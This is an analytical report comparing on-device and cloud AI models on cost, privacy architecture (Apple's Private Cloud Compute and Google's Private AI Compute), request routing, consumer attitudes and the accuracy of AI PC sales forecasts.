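A company that adds a Summarise button pays for each use if the model runs on a server, but not if it runs on the customer's computer. At the same assumed prices, summarising the 4,000-token contract in 300 tokens costs about $0.0008. If a million users each make one summary a day, the company pays $285,000 a year, which is a good reason to use a local model. For 10,000 users, it pays about $2,850, perhaps the cost of a week of an engineer's time.

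Testing can easily take longer than a week. Across Windows, macOS, Chrome and Edge, a Summarise button could run on nine combinations of model and hardware: Phi Silica or Aion Instruct on an NPU or a graphics card, Aion Instruct on an ordinary processor, two Apple models and two sizes of Gemini Nano. If the company checks 200 sample documents in five languages on each, it has 9,000 summaries to read. At a minute each, this takes 150 hours, compared with 17 hours for a single server model. The company has to repeat part of the work whenever Microsoft, Apple or Google replaces a model. Many customers' computers can't run any of these models, so the company must either provide a server model as well or accept that some people can't use the button.

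For small developers, Apple's free server models remove most of the remaining cost advantage of local models. To qualify, a developer must have fewer than two million first-time downloads and belong to the App Store Small Business Program, according to Apple (2026). Heise's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers* reports that the offer includes the largest model, that the programme is limited to developers with up to a million dollars in annual revenue, and that Apple hadn't yet set a price for bigger developers.

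The local model still works offline and has no quota. On Apple's private servers, Dittmar and colleagues hit a limit of roughly 1,000 requests a day for each device credential, and were sometimes blocked for one to two months after only 400 requests in a row. They were testing Apple's own features before outside developers had access, so the limits for apps may differ. Developers also don't know how much they will have to pay once an app passes two million downloads.

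### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

The free models run on Private Cloud Compute . Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains the design, and Dittmar and colleagues describe the tokens in more detail. When someone asks their Mac for a summary that needs the server, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The Mac proves to an Apple identity service that it is entitled to use the system and receives a pass, which it exchanges for a batch of single-use tokens. Apple signs the pass and the tokens "blindly". It can later confirm that a token is genuine, but can't tell which device received it.
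2. The Mac puts together the request, which consists of the text, the choice of model and some settings. The routing information attached to it leaves out anything that identifies the user.
3. A load balancer, the system that spreads work across the servers, offers the Mac a small group of them. Each server supplies an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. The Mac compares this with a public log of approved releases, to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't remove them unnoticed. If the software isn't in the log, the Mac sends nothing.
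4. The Mac encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it, then sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's internet address but can't read the request. The server reads the request but never sees the address.
5. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request. Every time it restarts, it also discards the encryption keys for its data storage, so anything left there by accident becomes unreadable.

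Engineers who run an ordinary cloud service can usually log in to a server to fix a fault, and could copy users' data while doing so. Apple built its servers without remote login, a debugging mode or general-purpose logging, and they can send out only a fixed list of measurements. The system also chooses servers without information about who the user is, which makes it hard to target one person. An attacker who took over a single server would see a small, random share of all users' requests.

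### What outsiders have checked

Apple gives outside researchers unusually good access to Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual copy of a server that researchers can run on a Mac with 16 GB of memory, published source code for some important components, and rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

Dittmar and colleagues took apart the software on the user's side and confirmed that it follows the published protocol. They also found that earlier requests didn't affect later answers. This is what you would expect from a server that deletes each request, but a server that secretly kept everything could behave the same way. In their experiments, a "single-use" token worked between two and five times, and the servers didn't check the signature on the longer-lasting pass, although the published code contains that check. These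 faults mostly weaken Apple's protection against abuse of the service. A third is closer to a privacy problem, because an extra value stored with each token can reveal which requests came from the same pass, and so from the same device, though not whose device it is. Only the server that handles the request receives everything needed to make the link. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the checks.

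A more serious flaw came to light in 2026. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the researcher Drinor found a fault in the program that prepares a server as it starts. An attacker could use it to plant files that changed the server's settings and sent its activity records elsewhere. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, those records included the name of the app that made each request, the length of the prompt and the time taken to answer, but not the prompt itself. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-20685*, the attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network. Apple fixed the fault and paid Drinor $150,000, its maximum for that kind of attack. Drinor tested the attack only in the virtual copy, and there is no evidence that anyone used it on real servers.

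Attestation confirmed that the server had the approved software but didn't cover the planted files, so it missed the change. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that attestation identifies a program without proving that it respects privacy. Somebody still has to read the software and work out what it does with the data.

Apple's server software is hard to check independently. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that researchers can't rebuild the programs from source to compare them with the published versions. Apple can also take up to 90 days after adding a release to the log to publish the software. Until then, people's devices may trust a version that no independent researcher has examined, although the log makes it very difficult for Apple to hide the release afterwards. Apple has commissioned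 an independent audit, but it covers the controls on setting up the servers.

### Apple's system on Google's servers

Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips until June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that its most demanding work would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. That work uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro, a model for complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software. Apple's graders were about 10% more satisfied with its text answers than with those of AFM 3 Cloud, the standard server model, which still runs on Apple's chips.

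The user's device still checks the software and accepts only releases that Apple has approved, but the hardware is different. Intel processors isolate each virtual machine from the rest of the computer, Nvidia's graphics processors protect the data while the model runs, and Google's Titan chip helps verify the machine. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. Where a compromised part could leak user data, it requires proof from security hardware made by at least two independent companies. Google Cloud worked with Apple on open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

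Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the system as a preview, with an updated security guide due later in the year. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that having several independent manufacturers makes it less likely that one company's faulty chip will defeat the whole system, but also makes users depend on more companies, more firmware and more supply chains.

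### What a user must still trust

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute not to store chats, which removes most of the points where an ordinary cloud request is exposed. If it works as Apple describes, the person with the contract gives up little privacy by using it. They also get a better summary than a 3-billion-parameter model could write.

Users of Apple's private servers still have to trust Apple to design and sign the hardware and software honestly, the relay company not to pool what it knows with Apple, and researchers to find flaws before criminals do. A local feature also requires trust in Apple's software, but the user can disconnect the computer from the internet and see whether the feature still works, which is impossible with a server. Private servers may not improve the legal position much, since a hospital would probably still need a HIPAA contract for one that decrypts patient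 records, however briefly.

Google has a similar system, *Private AI Compute*, and promises that nobody else can reach the user's data, "not even Google". It hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine the system. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, NCC Group's Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against a rogue employee, but not against Google "as a whole organization" deciding to expose the data. They considered this weakness unavoidable, because the maker of the chip that runs the model could build in a way to copy what it processes. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data without reading it, but only for simple tasks, and AI models need millions to billions of times more computation.

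The same reasoning applies to Apple, which designs its own server chips. The two systems differ more in who checks the software.

| System | Who makes the main chips | Who checks the server's software | What stays on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centres | Apple | The user's device, against a public log | Nothing after the reply |
| Private Cloud Compute in Google's cloud | Nvidia, Intel and Google | The user's device, for releases that Apple approved | Nothing after the reply |
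| Google's Private AI Compute (2025 review) | Google, and AMD for the supporting servers | Google's internal systems | Nothing after the reply, but Google plans a lasting memory |
| Ordinary cloud assistant | Various | The provider | Chats, according to the provider's policy |

In the version that NCC Group reviewed, the user's device trusted a key that Google held, and a central Google system decided which servers could use that key. Google published fingerprints of its programs in a ledger and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later. The Hacker News (2025) lists other features that resemble Apple's, including outside relays that hide users' IP addresses, anonymous tokens and no remote login to the chips that run the model. NCC Group found that an attacker might identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay. Google replied that the traffic of so many users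 makes this difficult in practice.

*SoK* (2025) reviewed the secure machines that large cloud companies rent out and found that most customers still had to rely on the provider to check its own machines. But InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which issues security certificates, now offers an independent check for some of Google's secure machines.

In September 2026 Google announced a bigger departure from the original idea. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced a memory layer that persists between requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that the aim is to give assistants continuity across a person's devices. This would make the assistant more useful. But a later breach could expose the stored memory, a risk that a server avoids by deleting everything, so the protections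 have to keep working for as long as the memory exists.

### How Siri AI divides the work

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, uses models on the user's device and on servers. Press accounts disagree about whose models they are. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) reports that the hardest requests go to a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple says the models it developed with Google run only on the device and on Private Cloud Compute. IDC's *WWDC 2026* (2026) adds that none of Siri AI runs on the systems behind Google's Gemini chatbot. Apple's account is the better source on where the data goes. Apple gives no parameter count for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, so its account doesn't settle whether the 1.2 trillion figure is right.

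Suppose someone says, "Find the contract Maria sent me and put the deadline in my calendar." On a Mac with one of Apple's more capable chips, a local model can turn the speech into text and later read the answer aloud. But searching messages, reading a document and acting in another app is the kind of task Apple assigns to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, so at least the relevant part of the contract probably goes to a server in Google's cloud. Owners of cheaper devices may depend on the server more. *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27*, a blogger's collection of reactions to the announcement, includes a report that the larger local model needs 12 GB of memory on an iPhone, which rules out the standard iPhone 17.

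Siri AI also has a separate app with a full chat history, which IDC says Apple syncs through iCloud. Even if the server doesn't keep the request, the conversation remains on the user's devices and in iCloud, where its safety depends on iCloud's protections.

Dittmar and colleagues tracked which features contacted the server on macOS 15.4, from 2025. Their study is the best evidence of how Apple divides everyday work between the computer and the server, though it predates Siri AI.

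| Ran on the Mac | Went to Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|
| Proofreading | Summaries of selected text |
| Rewriting, including changes of tone | Key points, lists and tables |
| Short previews of emails in the inbox | Summaries of whole emails and suggested replies |
| Image and emoji generation | Custom instructions |
| Removing objects from photos | |

On that version, pressing Summarise on the contract sent it to Apple's server without notifying the user, and no setting restricted Apple Intelligence to local models. Apple has since moved image and emoji generation to the server. The new models may have brought some text features back to the Mac, but Apple seems to be moving work to its servers as much as away from them. This counts against the Default claim for macOS, although users may not mind if the servers are private enough.

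### Routing by difficulty and by sensitivity

Any product that combines local and server models needs a rule for choosing between them. Apple's published descriptions suggest a rule based on difficulty, where the server gets whatever the local model can't do well. This rule saves the most money, cutting costs by about 74% in the simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues if the router never makes a mistake. But difficult requests are often private. A question about the boiling point of water can stay on the laptop, while a 20-page medical report or a search through a year of email goes to the server. The rule can also fail when the router sends a hard question to the small model.

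Routing by sensitivity sends private requests to the local model and everything else to a server, but software has trouble recognising what is private. It can detect card numbers, though Microsoft's filter for Recall missed some, and many secrets look ordinary. For example, "Can we move Thursday's meeting with the Danish team?" is sensitive if the two companies' talks are secret. Small error rates also add up. If two of the 20 daily requests in the worked example are sensitive and the router catches 95% of them, about 36 sensitive requests a year still go to the server. If it wrongly keeps 10% of the other 18 on the local model, the user gets a weaker answer almost twice a day for no benefit.

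A job with several steps can leak private data under either rule. When a server plans the work and hands the easy steps to the laptop, as Microsoft intends for GitHub Copilot's command-line version, it often needs the result of one step before it can plan the next. A local model might read a confidential file and report its contents to the server. To avoid this, the program has to control what the local model sends back as well as where each step runs.

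The AI search company Perplexity leaves the decision to the user. Its Portable Computer, released in August 2026, keeps files and AI tasks on the person's own hardware and uses a cloud model only with permission, according to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity's new local-first AI runs on your PC*. Of the three approaches, this is the easiest to understand, and it doesn't depend on software guessing what the user considers private. But it works only if people read the requests, and someone who sees the same one ten times a day will probably start to approve it automatically, as many people do with cookie banners. Permission also means more when the program shows the exact text it will send, because an assistant working through a folder may have added material the user has forgotten.

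## What people choose, and how earlier forecasts fared

Perplexity's program asks permission before text leaves the laptop, which makes sense only if people care where their text goes. Most say in surveys that they do, but most still use cloud assistants. How much weight the surveys deserve depends on why people's answers differ from their behavior.

### What people say

Survey researchers hardly ever ask people whether they would prefer a model that runs on their own computer. They usually ask about AI "in devices", which could equally well run on a server. Circana's *Most Consumers Are Aware of AI, but One-Third Don't Want It* (2026) reports that 86% of American adults knew about AI in phones and other devices, and that 35% of those weren't interested in having it. PC Gamer's *One third of consumers don't want AI on their devices* points out that 65% in the same survey wanted AI on at least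 one device. Nearly two-thirds of the uninterested said their devices already did what they needed, according to Chain Drug Review's *Consumers recognize AI in devices but resistance remains*. In the same group, 59% mentioned privacy and 43% didn't want to pay more.

Few people say they would pay extra for such features. In a 2025 survey by the technology site CNET, 3% of smartphone owners said they would, down from 6% the previous September (EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren't willing to pay*). CNET asked more than 2,200 American adults, and 11% said AI would make them upgrade, while 62% named price, according to Voronoi. Those answers are about phones, but there is no obvious reason to think laptop buyers would be keener.

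A survey by the Indian firm CyberMedia Research came closest to asking about local processing. IANS's *68 pc consumers prioritise AI features while buying smartphones* (2026) reports that 61% of its respondents believed on-device AI made a phone more responsive and more private. So most respondents accept the argument for local models, at least when an interviewer puts it to them. Qualcomm surveyed more than 12,000 owners and potential buyers of smartwatches and other wearables in six markets. About 70% wanted an AI agent to manage their devices and tasks, and nearly 60% wanted their data kept private or wanted to approve any sharing (Gangwar (2026), in *Qualcomm survey unsurprisingly finds people want AI agents on their wearables*). Qualcomm sells chips for this purpose, and people may be more protective of their health data than of drafts of their emails.

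Software developers, who know more than most people about where their data goes, also worry about it. In Stack Overflow's annual developer survey (2025), 81% of nearly 29,000 respondents had concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents, and 87% had concerns about accuracy. Running a small model locally can keep data on the computer, but small models are weakest on accuracy.

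### What people use

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Comparable figures are hard to find for Ollama or for LM Studio, a similar program with a chat window, because programs that work offline don't have to send usage data to their makers.

The developer survey asked people who use or build agents about their tools, which allows a rough comparison. Ollama was the most popular framework, used by 51% of the 3,758 people who answered that question, and ChatGPT was the most popular ready-made assistant, used by 82% of 8,323. That is about 1,900 Ollama users and 6,800 ChatGPT users, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Many had presumably used both, and some of the Ollama users may have chosen its cloud models. ChatGPT's lead must be far larger among the general public.

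Worry about data hasn't slowed adoption much either. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April 2026 poll used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 survey, although the two samples may differ. PPC Land's *81% of consumers fear AI data access but daily use keeps climbing* describes the same pattern in a 2026 survey of 1,448 American consumers by the company Shift. Privacy was their top concern (48%), ahead of accuracy (36%).

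Sales of AI PCs are weak evidence of demand for local models, because buyers mostly give other reasons for their purchases. IDC's *PCs and Tablets Expected to Grow in 2024* (2024) found that AI wasn't yet the main reason for buying a PC. Three months later, IDC found that eight in ten people who make IT decisions planned to invest in AI PCs (ITPro's *Global PC shipments surge in Q3 2025*). The two findings are compatible, because a company that replaces its laptops gets NPUs even if it didn't choose the laptops for them. Gartner (2026) concluded in January that local AI had yet to deliver significant productivity gains over cloud services, and that many organisations were upgrading to "future-proof their fleets". Intel's AI PC sales have since kept growing while the whole market shrinks, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel's AI PCs are selling*. This growth supports the Presence claim, which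 requires only the hardware.

The habit of going to a separate AI tool may also work against built-in features, such as a Rewrite button in every text box. PYMNTS's *The New AI Handshake* (2026) found that 41% of consumers prefer "AI you go to" over AI that comes to them. Power users and younger people were more open to AI that comes to them.

### Ten dollars or twelve

Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour the privacy paradox. The economists Acquisti, John and Loewenstein measured part of it in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). They gave shoppers in a mall one of two gift cards for answering a survey. One was an anonymous $10 card, and the other was a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to the shopper's name.

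Some shoppers received the $10 anonymous card and could swap it for the $12 one, which was not anonymous. About 52% kept the anonymous card. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, but only about 10% did. Both groups had the same options, so if people put a fixed price on their privacy, about the same share of each group should have ended up with the anonymous card. When shoppers chose between the cards without being given one first, 27% or 42% took the anonymous card, depending on which card the researchers listed first.

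Like the shopper with the $12 card, someone who opens Notepad on an ordinary PC starts with the less private option, AI that runs on a server, and has to make an effort to get more privacy. On this evidence, far more people would use local AI if it were the default than if they had to choose it, so the Default claim is the most important of the three for privacy in practice.

The experiment has limits because only two dollars were at stake, and a shopper with nothing embarrassing to buy loses little by being identified. Someone pasting a medical letter into a chatbot has more to lose. The shoppers also knew which card was private, whereas a user who presses Summarise often can't tell where the text goes. People who use cloud assistants may therefore care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests.

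### When the employer chooses

Employers can restrict AI tools that concern them. In the 2025 developer survey, 28% agreed that their company had strict rules against AI agent tools, and 41% disagreed. The question covered all kinds of agents, so some of those rules would also forbid local ones.

Organizations that ban a cloud AI service don't usually put a model on each laptop instead. In May 2023 Samsung barred employees from using ChatGPT and similar services on company devices after engineers had pasted in source code. It worked on its own AI tools and unveiled a family of models called Gauss that November. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025 the House reversed the ban and offered thousands of staff a version of Copilot with stronger data protection.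 The House had objected to the terms of the service, which Microsoft could change while still running the model in the cloud.

Bans on DeepSeek's app strengthened the case for open weights. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices in early 2025, largely because of worries about the company's access to data. In the same weeks, Microsoft announced versions of DeepSeek's model that would run on the NPU of a Copilot+ PC, so an organisation could use much of the technology without sending DeepSeek any data.

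Cloud companies can also meet laws or contracts that require data to stay in a country. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would process Copilot requests inside the customer's country in 15 countries by the end of 2026. This would not satisfy a client who wants nobody else to handle the data.

Some work is moving the other way. *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) describes firms dividing tasks between devices, their own servers and private cloud services to reduce costs and delays. Tunguz, a technology investor, moved routine agent tasks from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to a Qwen model on his laptop. He read the answers side by side and found that both models completed the tasks correctly. The larger model wrote neater documents, while the local one often used half as many tokens and finished sooner. He still thinks that large, complex jobs need a frontier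 model. This is the experience of only one enthusiastic user with a good laptop, but his split between routine and complex work fits the benchmark results.

### How the 2024 forecasts turned out

Market researchers made confident forecasts about AI PCs in 2024, and enough time has passed to check some of them. The table compares forecasts from Canalys' *AI-capable PCs forecast to make up 40% of global PC shipments* (March 2024) and Gartner (September 2024) with later counts. For 2024, it compares each firm's forecast with that firm's own count, as given by Gartner and by ITVARNews' *AI-capable PC shipment share rises to 23% in Q4 2024* (2025). The 2025 outcome is Gartner's estimate from August 2025.

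| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canalys | 2024 | 48 million (18%) | About 44 million (17%) |
| Gartner | 2024 | 43 million (17%) | 38 million (16%) |
| Canalys | 2025 | Over 100 million (40%) | 78 million (31%) |
| Gartner | 2025 | 114 million (43%) | 78 million (31%) |

Forecasts for the year in which they were made were a little high, and those for the following year were much too high. Gartner's figure for 2025 was 47% above its later estimate. ITPro's *AI PCs are set to surge in popularity in 2024* reports an earlier Gartner forecast of 54.5 million AI PCs for 2024, which turned out to be 43% too high.

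Gartner then pushed its forecast back again. In August 2025 it expected AI PCs to take 55% of the market in 2026, but six months later it no longer expected them to reach 50% until 2028. It blamed tariffs and hesitant buyers for the first revision and memory prices for the second. These causes have little to do with AI features, so even a forecaster who judged demand for local AI perfectly would have been wrong about AI PC sales.

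The long-range forecasts of AI PC shipments now look less likely to be met. In February 2024, IDC (2024) expected more than 167 million AI PCs in 2027, nearly 60% of all shipments. IDC now expects 227 million PCs of all kinds that year, so AI PCs would need a 74% share to reach that volume. Canalys forecast 205 million AI PCs for 2028, about 87% of the market IDC now expects. The forecast shares are easier to defend than the volumes. In June 2024, IDC (2024) predicted that nearly two out of three PCs shipped in 2028 would have an NPU, which could still happen.

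The early counts also made AI-capable PCs seem more common in the Windows market than they were. Apple shipped roughly 23 million of the AI-capable PCs in 2024, or 54%, and all its recent Macs have an NPU. Among the some 232 million other PCs, about 20 million were AI-capable, or less than 9%. Some of those had NPUs too slow to run Microsoft's own model.

Forecasts about software are harder to judge. In 2025, Gartner expected 40% of software vendors to prioritise AI on the PC by the end of 2026, up from 2% in 2024. The products in common use don't suggest that this has happened, but "prioritise" is vague enough that a survey could probably support the forecast. Gartner's prediction that several small language models would run locally on PCs in 2026 has come true, partly because of browsers. Its claim that AI laptops would be the only choice for large businesses by 2026 looks wrong, since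 a year later it expected 41% of 2026 laptops to have no NPU. Counterpoint Research's *AI-advanced PCs to surpass half of global shipments in 2026* called 2026 "the crossover year" in September 2025, before the worst of the memory shortage. HP's recent sales make that forecast look less unlikely than Gartner's revision does, but HP's figures also include PCs with slower NPUs.

### Forecasts made in 2026

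The newest forecasts are mostly about the models. They assume that people will keep their current hardware and that better models will be released to run on it, so a poor year for PC sales affects their accuracy less.

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* makes the boldest forecast. Claude Mythos is one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Pateder estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models by about four months, then adds the time until a model of the same ability fits on an ordinary laptop. His table gives a date for each combination of ability and memory, with memory ranging from what a $1,000 machine has today to what a $5,000 machine has. The dates are for equal benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance in real use 6 to 12 months later.

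By a rough estimate, the 2029 forecast is plausible, but it depends heavily on how far cheap laptops lag behind the frontier, which nobody has measured well. Suppose the lag is two years, about twice the longest that Epoch AI found for a 32 GB graphics card. Cheap laptops would then match the mid-2026 frontier in mid-2028, and everyday use would catch up between the end of 2028 and mid-2029. If the lag is three years, the date slips to 2030.

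Pateder calls his dates conservative because they assume no progress in laptops. That was a safe assumption for decades, but at current memory prices the $1,000 laptop of 2028 could have less memory than today's, and the dates in that column would then move later.

Another of his arguments matters more for the Displacement claim. He often asks Claude about cooking, fitness and cars, and hasn't noticed newer models answering much better. If a smarter model no longer adds much for most everyday questions, local models have a fixed level of quality to reach. But he notes that $20 a month buys practically unlimited use of a model far better than he needs. People who already have that subscription, or use the free version, gain little by switching once local models are good enough.

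*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, doubling every 10.7 months. The article extrapolates to about 75 by May 2027, but this doesn't match that rate, which would give 102. That is above the index's maximum, so growth has to slow within a year. Adding the average yearly gain of 18.5 points instead gives about 65. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, a fifth of the space the top-scoring model needs.

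Ahmad Osman predicted at a conference that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model from China, by late 2027, and called that estimate conservative (AI Engineer (2026)). Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months for such a card is consistent with his prediction. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation. If that continued for long, the lag would fall to days, but SemiAnalysis itself sees less danger for the frontier companies than the trend might suggest. Open models that catch up are also not necessarily small. In *Let's quantify how unevenly spread*, the blogger solresol expects each ability to pass from specialised systems to frontier models, then open-weight ones, then home graphics cards and finally ordinary office computers. He says he has a terrible record as a forecaster and has always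 erred by expecting too little.

The forecasts for organisations are vaguer. IDC (2025) expects "up to 50%" of companies' AI processing in the Asia-Pacific region to run on endpoints or edge nodes by 2030. Its reasons are speed, lower data-centre costs and control over sensitive data. Any share from zero to 50% would make this forecast correct, and an edge node can be an on-site server rather than a user's own computer.

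### What moved to the device before, and what moved away

Speech recognition moved from the PC to remote servers and then back onto the user's device. Dragon NaturallySpeaking turned continuous speech into text on a PC in 1997. When Siri launched in 2011, it sent recordings to Apple's servers because the better models were too large for a phone. In 2019 Google put a speech recogniser of about 80 megabytes on its Pixel phones, where the older design had needed a search file of nearly 2 gigabytes. The new one could show words as the user spoke them, even without a connection. The task also stayed the same size while the hardware improved, and the Displacement claim depends on the same being true of everyday questions.

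Translation followed a similar path. In 2018 Google offered offline neural translation, which needed a file of 35 to 45 megabytes for each language. It was mainly useful to travellers with no signal. The translation website continued to run on Google's servers, because anyone with a connection could get better translations there for free.

Where photos were stored determined where photo search ran. Google Photos, launched in 2015, analysed pictures on Google's servers, where people had uploaded them. In 2016 Apple began recognising faces and objects on the device, where its customers' photos already were. Apple also earned its money from the device and presented the choice as a matter of privacy. This is the only case here in which privacy plausibly influenced the design, and Apple, rather than its users, made the choice.

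Mail and office work moved towards the web although every PC could already do both well. Gmail offered a gigabyte of free storage in 2004, and two years later Google let several people edit one document in a browser. Keeping a file on one computer became inconvenient for people who used two computers or worked with others. Microsoft also had a financial reason to follow, because Office 365 (2011) turned an occasional purchase into a monthly payment. This is a discouraging precedent for local AI, since good enough local programs lost to ones that made sharing easier.

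Advocates of local models prefer a comparison with the 1970s, when companies rented time on a central computer and reached it through a terminal, much as people reach a cloud assistant today. Personal computers then took over much of that work, and advocates argue that small models will likewise take over much of the work now done in data centres.

Grosch's law, a rule of thumb from the 1950s, held that a computer costing twice as much did four times the work, so sharing a large one was cheapest. Microprocessors reversed this by making computation cheaper on small machines. In 1979, the spreadsheet VisiCalc gave people a reason to buy a small computer. It recalculated immediately, had no per-use charge and didn't require permission from the computer department. A PC could also do the whole job, without sending harder spreadsheets to a mainframe.

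Local models share some of those attractions, including unmetered use without anyone's permission, but they don't yet have the same cost advantage. Large shared machines are again the cheaper option because they can process many users' requests together in batches. Cloud assistants also answer quickly and have free versions, whereas time-sharing had slow terminals and hourly charges. And PC buyers in the 1980s could expect memory prices to fall in most years, but people buying laptops for local models in 2026 have seen them rise.
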